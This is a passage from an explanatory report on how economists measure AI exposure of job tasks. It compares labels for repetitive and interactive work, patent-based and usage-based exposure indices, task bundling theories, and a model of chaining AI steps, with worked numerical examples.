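The accountant does the same work in both columns. Splitting tasks further wouldn't necessarily continue the trend. If someone broke the restructuring advice into steps such as opening the file, looking up tax rates and typing the letter, many of the steps would look repetitive, and the share of repetitive work would rise again.

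The result also depends on whether the forecaster counts hours or tasks. Two of the original five tasks (40 percent) are repetitive and independent, compared with two of seven (29 percent) after the split. O*NET doesn't record hours, so many researchers count tasks. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) instead estimates time from O*NET's frequency ratings. It converts each answer into a number of occurrences per year, up to 2,080 for "hourly or more", and divides each task's average by the total for the occupation.

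This method treats every occurrence of every task as equally long. Suppose an accountant answers one five-minute query each working day (260 a year) and spends a full eight-hour day on a set of accounts twice a month (24 a year). The queries take about 22 hours a year and the accounts take 192, but weighting by frequency alone would assign the queries 92 percent of the combined time. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their shares may underweight rare but long tasks. If variable work tends to come in long stretches, the shares will make occupations look more repetitive than they are.

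### Labels matched to AI patents

Kim and colleagues tested both labels against AI patents. They first sorted the patents by whether later inventors built on the earlier technology or moved away from it. Their disruption index for a patent is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later patents that cite only this patent, b the number that cite both it and the earlier patents it drew on, and c the number that cite only the earlier ones. If a is 30 and b and c are both 10, D is 20/50, or 0.4. They called the top quarter of AI patents "disruptive" and the bottom quarter "consolidating", meaning that those patents extend existing technology. The labels make many patents look more different than they are, because the index can run from −1 to 1 but patents close to the two cutoffs scored about −0.004 and 0.03.

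They then used a language model to measure how closely the wording of each O*NET task resembled the summary of each patent. A task counted as affected by AI if its best match was among the closest tenth. This gave 536 tasks matched to consolidating patents and 397 matched to disruptive ones. For comparison, they added 933 tasks without a close match, for a total of 1,866.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, labeled these tasks. Under the rubric, a task was repetitive if it followed the same standardized procedures with little variation, and variable if the procedures changed often and each case needed its own decisions. A task was interactive only if it involved collaboration with "either alignment or co-creation". Under that definition, resetting a caller's password would probably count as independent. The prompts used one example, investigating a union complaint, to illustrate both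 interactive and variable work, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to give the two labels together.

To see whether the labels were related to the patents, Kim and colleagues shuffled the labels among the tasks 500 times and recorded how many of each kind landed in each group by chance. A z-score then gives the distance between the real share and the average shuffled share, in standard deviations. Researchers usually want a score of at least 1.96, which chance alone would produce in either direction only about 5 percent of the time. The table shows which label was more common than expected in each group, with its z-score. "Predictable" and "individual" are the paper's words for repetitive and independent:

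| Attribute | Consolidating patents | Disruptive patents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Predictable, 6.6 | Unpredictable, 1.2 |
| Working with others | Individual, 4.8 | Individual, 1.8 |
| Kind of effort | Physical, 6.7 | Mental, 3.8 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that disruptive AI affects mental and unpredictable tasks but not collaborative ones. Only the result for mental tasks meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scores for the other two attributes, 1.2 and 1.8, are too low to rule out chance, so the data provide little evidence about how disruptive patents relate to either one.

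The scores for consolidating patents are far too high to be luck, but a high z-score doesn't mean a large difference. If half of all 1,866 tasks were predictable, a z-score of 6.6 would mean that about 62 percent of the tasks matched to consolidating patents were predictable. A forecaster who knew only that a task was predictable would still often be wrong about whether it matched a consolidating patent.

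The finding about predictability also depends on who did the labeling. As a check, 24 people recruited online labeled 77 of the tasks. Three people labeled each task, and the majority answer was final. GPT-4o matched that answer on 79 percent of tasks for whether the work was individual or collaborative, but on only 66 percent for predictability. Kim and colleagues don't report kappa. If GPT-4o and the people each called half the tasks predictable, 66 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.32. If each called 70 percent predictable, kappa would be 0.20. With the same splits for individual or collaborative work, kappa would be 0.58 or 0.51.

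Three of the researchers then labeled the disputed tasks themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 80% of the time on both attributes. They took this as confirmation that its labels were accurate. But they had also designed the rubric, and the online raters hadn't seen its worked examples. Their agreement is stronger evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubric as they intended than that other people would describe the work the same way.

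When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 77 tasks, GPT-4o's labels still linked consolidating patents to predictable work, with a z-score of 1.9. With the human labels, the score was slightly below zero. The people also tended to label tasks without a close patent match as predictable, while GPT-4o tended to label them as unpredictable. Only 28 of the 77 tasks matched a consolidating patent, so these differences don't overturn the main result. The link to individual work was somewhat more reliable, since it had the same direction with both sets of labels.

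Even with perfect labels, the study would be better evidence about robots than about language models, because the patents date from 2015 to 2019 and the search terms used to find them included "robot" and "control methods". The strongest result for consolidating patents is their link to physical work, so predictable, individual tasks may match them mainly because such tasks are common in factories. Patent summaries also tend to describe devices and methods, so the description of a task that involves teamwork may not resemble them in wording even if AI could do the task.

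### Nonroutine work in Germany

Another study based on patents, *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (Özgül, Fregin and colleagues, 2024), reached the less traditional conclusion stated in its title. It combined the work histories of about 3 million German workers from 2012 to 2019 with a measure by the economist Michael Webb. Webb's measure scores each occupation separately for its exposure to robots, software and AI, based on what patents for each technology describe.

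The researchers grouped occupations by their main kind of task, using the economists' five categories, and compared their scores for exposure to robots, software and AI. Occupations with mostly manual work were the most exposed to robots, whether the work was routine or not. Nonroutine interactive occupations were less exposed to software than routine ones, as the older theory predicts. But nonroutine analytic occupations were more exposed to AI than routine ones. Exposure to AI also rose with the skill an occupation required, while exposure to robots and software fell.

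These results fit the view that variety doesn't protect mental work from machine learning. They are weaker evidence about interaction, because the analytic category includes management, supervision and leadership. A supervisor who spends the day talking to staff could count as an analytic worker. The scores also describe whole occupations rather than single tasks.

Exposure also did not mean that workers lost out in those years. Özgül and colleagues found that wages grew 2.3 percentage points more over the whole period for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. Workers in exposed occupations were only very slightly more likely to become unemployed or move to marginal jobs.

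### The "GPTs are GPTs" rubric

Patents show what inventors wanted to protect, often years before anyone uses the invention. Most recent measures instead ask directly whether AI could help with a task. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, led by a team at OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4 applied the usual test of exposure, whether a language model could halve the time a task takes at the same quality. Each task went into one of four classes:

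| Class | Meaning | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No such saving | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone could do it | 1 |
| E2 | It would take additional software built on the model | 0.5 |
| E3 | It would take the ability to process images | 0.5 |

An occupation's exposure is then an average over its tasks. The paper estimated that 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19 percent had at least half.

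The rubric doesn't mention repetition or interaction, which makes it useful for testing the two attributes, because any link between them and the scores wouldn't be true by definition. But raters' own beliefs about such work may still affect their scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric. One model's average exposure score was 3.6 times another's. The models' scores differed most for supervisory roles and for occupations that combine mental with physical work. Supervisory work is often both variable and interactive, so the scores are least reliable for some of the occupations where the two attributes most need testing.

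Lund and colleagues cite research that compared a decade of AI exposure measures and found that they were only weakly correlated with one another, and sometimes negatively. A finding that repetitive work is more exposed on one measure may therefore not hold on another.

### Scores from the ILO and the US government

For *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, asked 1,640 workers in Poland to rate how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group. After removing incomplete answers, the researchers had 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed 608 of these tasks, and the researchers then used two language models to weigh the workers' average against the experts' and set an adjusted score. A language model used these adjusted scores to predict scores for the remaining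 tasks.

The scores depended heavily on who gave them. The workers gave one welding task 0.43 out of 1, while the experts gave it 0.05 because generative AI can't hold a welding torch. For keeping records of children's classes, the experts gave the higher score, 0.43 against 0.16. Workers who often used AI tended to give higher scores. For more than nine in ten tasks, no respondent reported doing anything similar at work, so the workers were mostly judging tasks they didn't do themselves.

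Gmyrek and colleagues put 13 occupations in their highest exposure category. Most are clerical, including data entry clerks, typists and bookkeeping clerks, whose work is largely repetitive and independent. But average scores for clerical occupations had fallen since the ILO's 2023 index, partly because tasks such as taking meeting notes needed more human effort than expected. Scores had risen for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations, whose work is more variable. Manual occupations scored low even where the work is very repetitive. Exposure seems to depend more on whether work is digital or physical than on whether it is repetitive or variable.

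(The index also refers to "task variability", but this means how much the exposure scores differ among an occupation's tasks. A clerk with ten equally exposed tasks has low task variability, however much the cases differ.)

The clerical results also conflict with the German study, in which occupations in business organization, law and administration had low exposure to AI. Webb's measure uses patents that predate the language models the ILO asked about, and those models are much better at office writing than the AI in most of the earlier patents. So whether repetitive office work is highly exposed depends on which kind of AI a forecaster means.

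In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced its own measure of AI exposure in *Employment Projections* (2026), alongside job forecasts for 2025 to 2035. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines five existing sources, some theoretical and some based on observed use, and sorts occupations into four categories by their exposure relative to one another. The ranking therefore wouldn't change if AI became able to do twice as much of every occupation. The theoretical sources also assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

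Neither the ILO nor the Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks its results down by repetition or interaction. Researchers could add O*NET's ratings of both attributes to either measure, but they would again be comparing whole occupations.

### Exposure by type of task

Bouquet and Sheffi provide a breakdown closer to the one a forecaster needs. They had a language model label each O*NET task as routine or nonroutine, and as manual, cognitive or interpersonal. They then used their time shares to work out which kinds of task made up the exposed and unexposed parts of American work:

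| Exposure | Share of all work | Main kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| To a language model alone | About 15% | Routine cognitive |
| To software built on a language model | About 40% | Nonroutine and interpersonal cognitive |
| None | About 45% | Manual and nonroutine interpersonal |

The old expectation about repetitive work seems to hold for a chatbot on its own. When other software is counted too, most of the additional exposed work is nonroutine or involves other people. Some of that software has since become standard. By 2026, researchers updating the rubric treated an AI system that can browse the web and use office programs as a basic model that needs no extra software.

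Interpersonal work appears in both of the larger groups, so interaction alone doesn't separate exposed tasks from unexposed ones. Whether the interaction is part of mental or manual work seems to matter more. But the table shows only the makeup of each group, which doesn't tell us how likely each kind of task is to be exposed. Nonroutine tasks could make up most of a group just because they are common.

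The labels deserve some caution. Bouquet and Sheffi compared the occupational totals from their labels with older measures and found an average correlation of 0.61. The match was much weaker for some categories, including routine cognitive work, where the older measure accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the new one. The first row of the table depends on that category. The six categories also leave out routine interpersonal tasks, so the breakdown can't show how exposed billing calls are.

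### What people use Claude for

With records of actual use, researchers don't have to guess what AI could do. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic matched O*NET tasks to conversations with Claude and to requests that other companies' software sent it. As *Who Counts as Exposed?* explains, a task gets a score above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and scored at least 0.5 under the "GPTs are GPTs" rubric. Tasks that meet both conditions get a score between 0.5 and 1, which is higher for automation than for augmentation.

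Because of the second condition, this measure isn't independent of the 2023 scores. If raters in 2023 thought a language model couldn't help with a task, the task scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. Researchers therefore can't use these data to check whether raters underestimated AI on interactive work, because the measure gives a zero to the tasks that would show it.

Only 7.6 percent of the matched tasks have a score above zero. The rest may be tasks that AI can't do, but they may also be tasks for which workers use other products, as lawyers may use specialized legal ones, or haven't tried AI yet. Claude is used most in computing, mathematics and other knowledge work. Much of this work is variable, which fits the evidence that AI can now do a lot of variable mental work, but the pattern also reflects who uses Claude.

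*Who Counts as Exposed?* tests the older scores against the use data. Among tasks that the 2023 rubric rated at least 0.5, it measures how often a task with recorded use scored higher than one without, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. The 2023 scores gave 54 percent, while averages of scores from seven newer models gave 64 to 67 percent. So the older scores barely help identify which of the supposedly exposed tasks people bring to Claude.

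### How the choice of measure changes the answer

*Who Counts as Exposed?* also varied the credit for tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or the ability to process images. In the original rubric this credit is 0.5, but no data can show what it ought to be. The table gives the number of American workers in occupations with an average exposure above 0.5. The new index comes in two versions, one of which the researchers adjusted to fit recorded use of Claude:

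| Credit | 2023 scores | New index | New index, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Both versions of the new index give a higher count of exposed workers than the 2023 scores do with no credit, and a far lower count with full credit. A reported rise or fall in AI exposure since 2023 could therefore depend on the amount of credit chosen.

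This choice also affects comparisons of task types. In Bouquet and Sheffi's breakdown, exposure to a language model alone came mostly from routine tasks, while exposure through further software came mostly from nonroutine or interpersonal tasks. Most of the exposure would therefore be in repetitive work if a measure gave no credit for further software, but in variable and interactive mental work if it gave full credit.

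The new index changed some occupations' scores a lot. In the version adjusted to Claude use, market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, while general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. The researchers describe the occupations that fell most as physically constrained or involving real-time interaction. Because of how they built the index, this is weak evidence that interaction protects work from automation.

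Under its rubric, the models must score tasks dominated by in-person requirements as having no exposure. The models also first receive O*NET ratings, which include how often people have face-to-face discussions and how important continuous repetition is. If interactive occupations get low scores, the models may just have followed the instructions. This makes sense for an index meant to describe how people work in practice, and is a problem only if a forecaster uses the scores to test whether interaction or repetition matters.

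### A fairer test of the two attributes

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by finalizing the labels before they look at any exposure scores, and by using scores from models that weren't given ratings of repetition or interaction. *Who Counts as Exposed?* produced scores without the O*NET ratings, although the rule about in-person work still applied. It would also help to analyze physical tasks separately, since a language model can't do physical work such as welding, however repetitive it is.

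The comparison should then be between tasks in the same occupation. A bank teller explains standard fees to customers and balances the cash drawer. Both tasks are repetitive, but only explaining fees is interactive. If repetitive tasks that are interactive consistently scored lower on AI exposure than repetitive tasks done independently, across hundreds of occupations, this would be good evidence that interaction reduces exposure.

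Such a test would need human labels for far more than the 77 tasks in Kim and colleagues' check. In the earlier example, random mislabeling shrank a real gap of 30 points to 18. With about 38 tasks in each group, the margin of error on the 18-point gap would be around 22 points, so researchers could easily miss it. With 1,000 tasks in each group, the margin would be about 4 points. If three people labeled each of those 2,000 tasks on both attributes, they would make 12,000 judgments, less than a quarter of the number of ratings the ILO used from its survey in Poland.

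## How ties between tasks change what the labels predict

A forecaster who adds up task labels, even perfect ones, assumes that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. Suppose a bank employee spends half the week researching borrowers' finances, which is independent work, and the other half meeting them. If AI does the research, the forecaster would conclude that half the job remains. But the employee may run worse meetings without having done the research, or spend hours reading what the AI found.

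"GPTs are GPTs", the source of the exposure scores, raised this problem in 2023. In a passage that Lund and colleagues quote, it says it is unclear how far occupations can be broken down into tasks, and that its exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown misrepresents how people work. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, describes the mistake as treating a job like a checklist and crossing out the exposed tasks one by one.

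How well one task is done can also change the value of doing another well. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains this with the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job succeeds only when every task goes right, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each task. A worker who gets each of five tasks right 90 percent of the time gets all five right only 59 percent of the time. If AI takes over four of them and gets each right 99 percent of the time, the total rises to 86 percent. Raising the worker's success rate on the remaining task by one percentage point then adds 0.96 points to the total, up from 0.66 before. A count of labels would treat that task as a fifth of the job in both cases.

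### Weak and strong bundles

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu develop this objection in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026). In Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), Garicano describes a messy job as one whose output is "the product of many different tasks, many of which affect each other". His example is a head of engineering who decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and must then negotiate these decisions with the workers and senior managers.

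*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can help with one task while the worker still does both, or it can do that task alone and leave the worker with the other. If separating the tasks costs little, they form a weak bundle and AI takes over one of them. If separating them costs a lot, they form a strong bundle and the worker keeps both.

Garicano's essay, Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, gives three reasons why separation can be expensive:

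- Unpredictable demand. A customer may call about a simple bug and turn out to have a much more complicated problem, so the firm can't decide in advance which calls to give to a machine.
- Spillovers. Doing one task can make a worker better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
- Joint measurement. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, it is hard to tell whose fault it was. Banks and regulators want someone they can hold responsible.

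None of these depends on how difficult the tasks are. In *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026), Garicano points out that chess is extremely hard for people but was among the first things computers mastered.

Truck driving is Garicano's example of a job with almost no bundle. Someone else loads the truck and someone else plans the route, so the driver has close to a single task. Garicano thinks regulation provides most of the protection such jobs have. Now that machines can drive, the variety of traffic gives the driver little protection, and the job has few other tasks that would still require a person.

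Garicano's favorite example of a messy job is the bank relationship manager, who looks after small-business clients. AI can research a client's finances well, but he argues that this work "cannot just be peeled off and done by somebody else" because it feeds directly into the meeting with the client. This may overstate the difficulty, since executives often go into meetings with a briefing their staff wrote, and a relationship manager might learn enough from a good one too.

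Radiologists read scans, but they also take responsibility for diagnoses, discuss treatment with colleagues and patients, and train others. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the country has a persistent shortage of radiologists. The shortage fits the theory, but an aging population also needs more scans, so we can't tell from the shortage how much of the demand for radiologists is due to bundling.

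The theory can also become circular, as "routine" can, if people call a bundle strong only after the job has survived. The book's test is whether the rest of the job would fall apart if one task were removed, but this helps a forecaster only if someone can answer it beforehand. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a Markus' Academy summary of one of his talks, good research on which bundles will survive is still lacking.

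### Employment and pay when a bundle comes apart

Suppose 100 relationship managers at a bank serve 2,000 clients. Each client needs an hour of research and an hour of meetings a week, so each manager looks after 20 clients in a 40-hour week. The bank would need only 50 managers to hold all the meetings if the bundle is weak and AI does all the research, but it would need 75 if the bundle is strong and AI only halves the research time.

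A strong bundle therefore keeps a person in the job, but some workers may still lose theirs. To keep all 100 managers busy, the number of clients would have to double in the first case and grow by a third in the second. Garicano and colleagues find that when bundles are weak, automation replaces workers in the ordinary way once demand is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls. According to Owens, they expect the people who used to do the automated task to crowd into the remaining one, where the extra supply of labor lowers pay.

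Travel agents don't fit this prediction about pay very well. Silicon Continent uses them as an example of a weak bundle, because websites could easily take over flight searches and ticketing. Employment fell by more than 60 percent from its peak around 2000, but weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. The agents who remained had moved to planning expensive trips. Presumably many of the others couldn't or didn't want to do that work, so they didn't compete for it and push down its price.

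Firms also decide which tasks to bundle. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that a strong bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert one. For example, a relationship manager at a bank might use AI to take over the research that a junior analyst used to prepare. The manager's job would survive with more tasks, and the analyst's would disappear.

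### Whether automation removes the expert or the simple part

If the work left after automation requires expertise, most people can't move into it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Automating the simple tasks then leaves a harder job that fewer people can do, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks opens the job to more people, so pay falls and employment rises.

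They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose repetitive tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, which was the simpler part of their work, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation:

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
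|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

A forecaster who knew only that both occupations had many repetitive tasks would have expected similar results. Many other things changed over those 38 years, but Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer.

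Their measure of expertise may not suit interactive work. A task scores as more expert if its description contains uncommon words that belong to a particular field, such as engineering or masonry. Calming a grieving customer takes considerable skill, but its description uses ordinary words, so it could score as simple.

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found early signs of the same effect from AI. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that they analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In occupations with many exposed tasks, postings fell 6.1 percent on average. Pay rose where AI could do the simpler part of the job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the expert part, as with junior software engineers.

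In the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink explains that the difference in pay appears even between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. A count of tasks can't explain that difference. The fall in postings is harder to interpret because it was larger in countries with strict employment protection. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they were unsure whether they would need the workers later, not because AI was already doing the work.

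### Chains of steps

The order of tasks can matter as well as their difficulty. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and either have a person check the result or pass it unchecked to another AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps with a single check at the end.

Suppose each attempt at a chain takes a worker t minutes to set up and check, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. If the failures are uncorrelated and the worker repeats the whole chain until every step succeeds, the expected time is

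t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Take a loan renewal with five steps: gather the accounts, calculate the ratios, call the customer, draft a recommendation and update the records. Only a person can make the call. Each step takes a person 10 minutes. AI succeeds at each of the other four 90 percent of the time, and an attempt takes the worker 4 minutes however many steps it covers:

| How the bank does the work | Expected minutes |
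|---|---|
| A person does every step | 50 |
| AI does four steps, with a check after each | 27.8 |
| AI does two steps before the call and two after it, as two chains | 19.9 |
| A person calls first, then AI does four steps as one chain | 16.1 |

The five tasks have the same labels in every row, but the bank saves more time if it can put the call first. That may not be possible if the officer needs to see the accounts to know what to ask.

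Whether a person or AI does a step can also depend on the steps around it. Suppose the officer can calculate the ratios in 3 minutes, while a separate AI attempt would take 4.4 minutes on average. If the calculation stands alone, the officer should do it by hand. But if the call comes first, doing the calculation by hand breaks up the four-step chain, and the four steps take 12.4 minutes instead of 6.1. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* concludes that firms may therefore give AI some steps that people do better.

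This result depends heavily on assuming that a long chain takes no longer to check than a single step. A wrong figure from the first step could be hard to spot in a well-written recommendation. If setting up and checking the four-step chain properly took 12 minutes, the chain would take 18.3 minutes on average, slightly longer than checking each step separately.

Ties between tasks can therefore make a task either less or more likely to be automated. The relationship manager's research may stay with a person because it is tied to a meeting that AI can't hold, while the loan officer's calculation goes to AI because it sits between steps that AI can do.

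*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* suggests that interactive work often breaks up chains. A lecturer can research a topic, find examples and draft slides in one block, so AI could do all of it before the lecturer checks the result. A tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions, so chaining saves less. But if AI learns to handle the conversation too, it could take over the whole session at once. Work protected by one difficult step can therefore lose that protection abruptly. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the cost of a two-step process falls only from 18 to about 12.5 as AI improves over a wide range. Once AI is reliable enough to do both steps in one chain, the cost falls quickly towards 2.

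The researchers tested the model on 872 O*NET occupations. They had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order, then marked the tasks for which people had used Claude. These tasks came in longer runs than in 1,000 random reorderings, although the average run was only 1.45 tasks. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with Claude if a task next to it was too. This difference fell to 4 or 5 points when the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. People also used Claude for a smaller share of tasks in occupations where the tasks exposed to AI were more scattered, but this result was clear only when the researchers counted tasks that need extra software as exposed.

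These results fit the model but don't show that anyone used AI in chains. The language model may have put similar tasks next to each other, such as writing a press release and writing a speech, and people may use Claude for both just because it writes well. Records of the order in which people actually did their tasks would be much better evidence.

### What task labels can still do

Task labels are still useful. The chain model can't predict which steps firms will join together without data on which steps AI can do. In tests of the model, occupations with a 10-point higher share of exposed tasks had a 1.2 to 6.6 point higher share of tasks done with Claude, so scores for single tasks partly predicted use.

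Jesuthasan and Boudreau treat labeling as only a first step. They also ask whether a manager can separate the tasks without much disruption, which is close to the test in *Messy Jobs*. The objection applies mainly to forecasters who add up the labels and treat the total as the share of a job that will disappear.

### Whether interactive and variable tasks have stronger ties

The labels would be more useful if they also indicated how strongly a task is tied to others, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Garicano's "unpredictable demand" is a kind of variability, and he argues that jobs become messier when they involve relationships. People also learn things in conversation that help with their other tasks, as the radiologist does from the patient.

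A senior manager at a Chinese customer service firm told Wu that separating delicate tasks from routine ones would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and cost too much to coordinate. But this is one manager's judgment, and other firms already let AI answer routine requests and pass the difficult ones to people. A password reset, for example, is interactive but has almost no connection to the agent's next call.

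Some repetitive and independent tasks have strong ties too, such as fitting a part and checking it by feel in the assembly work that Pfeiffer studied. Writing a mathematical proof is a variable task in which each step depends on earlier ones, but AI can do every step, so the ties between steps don't protect the mathematician.

O*NET can't show how strongly two tasks are tied because it lists tasks without their order or any measure of how they affect each other. Employers' software records could show how often workers switch between the two tasks. Researchers could also look for firms that already divide the tasks between two people. If many banks have analysts do the research and relationship managers hold the meetings, and their results are as good as when one person does both, the tie can't be very strong.

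An experiment would give a more direct answer. A bank could choose half of its relationship managers at random, have AI do their research and measure how the rest of their work changes. Suppose this frees 10 hours a week, but the managers spend 3 hours reading the results and their meetings take 2 hours longer in total. The tie between research and their other work would then use up half of the time saved. Researchers could compare this fraction for interactive and independent tasks in the same jobs, and for variable and repetitive ones. If it varied as much among tasks of the same kind as between kinds, forecasters would have to measure the ties separately.
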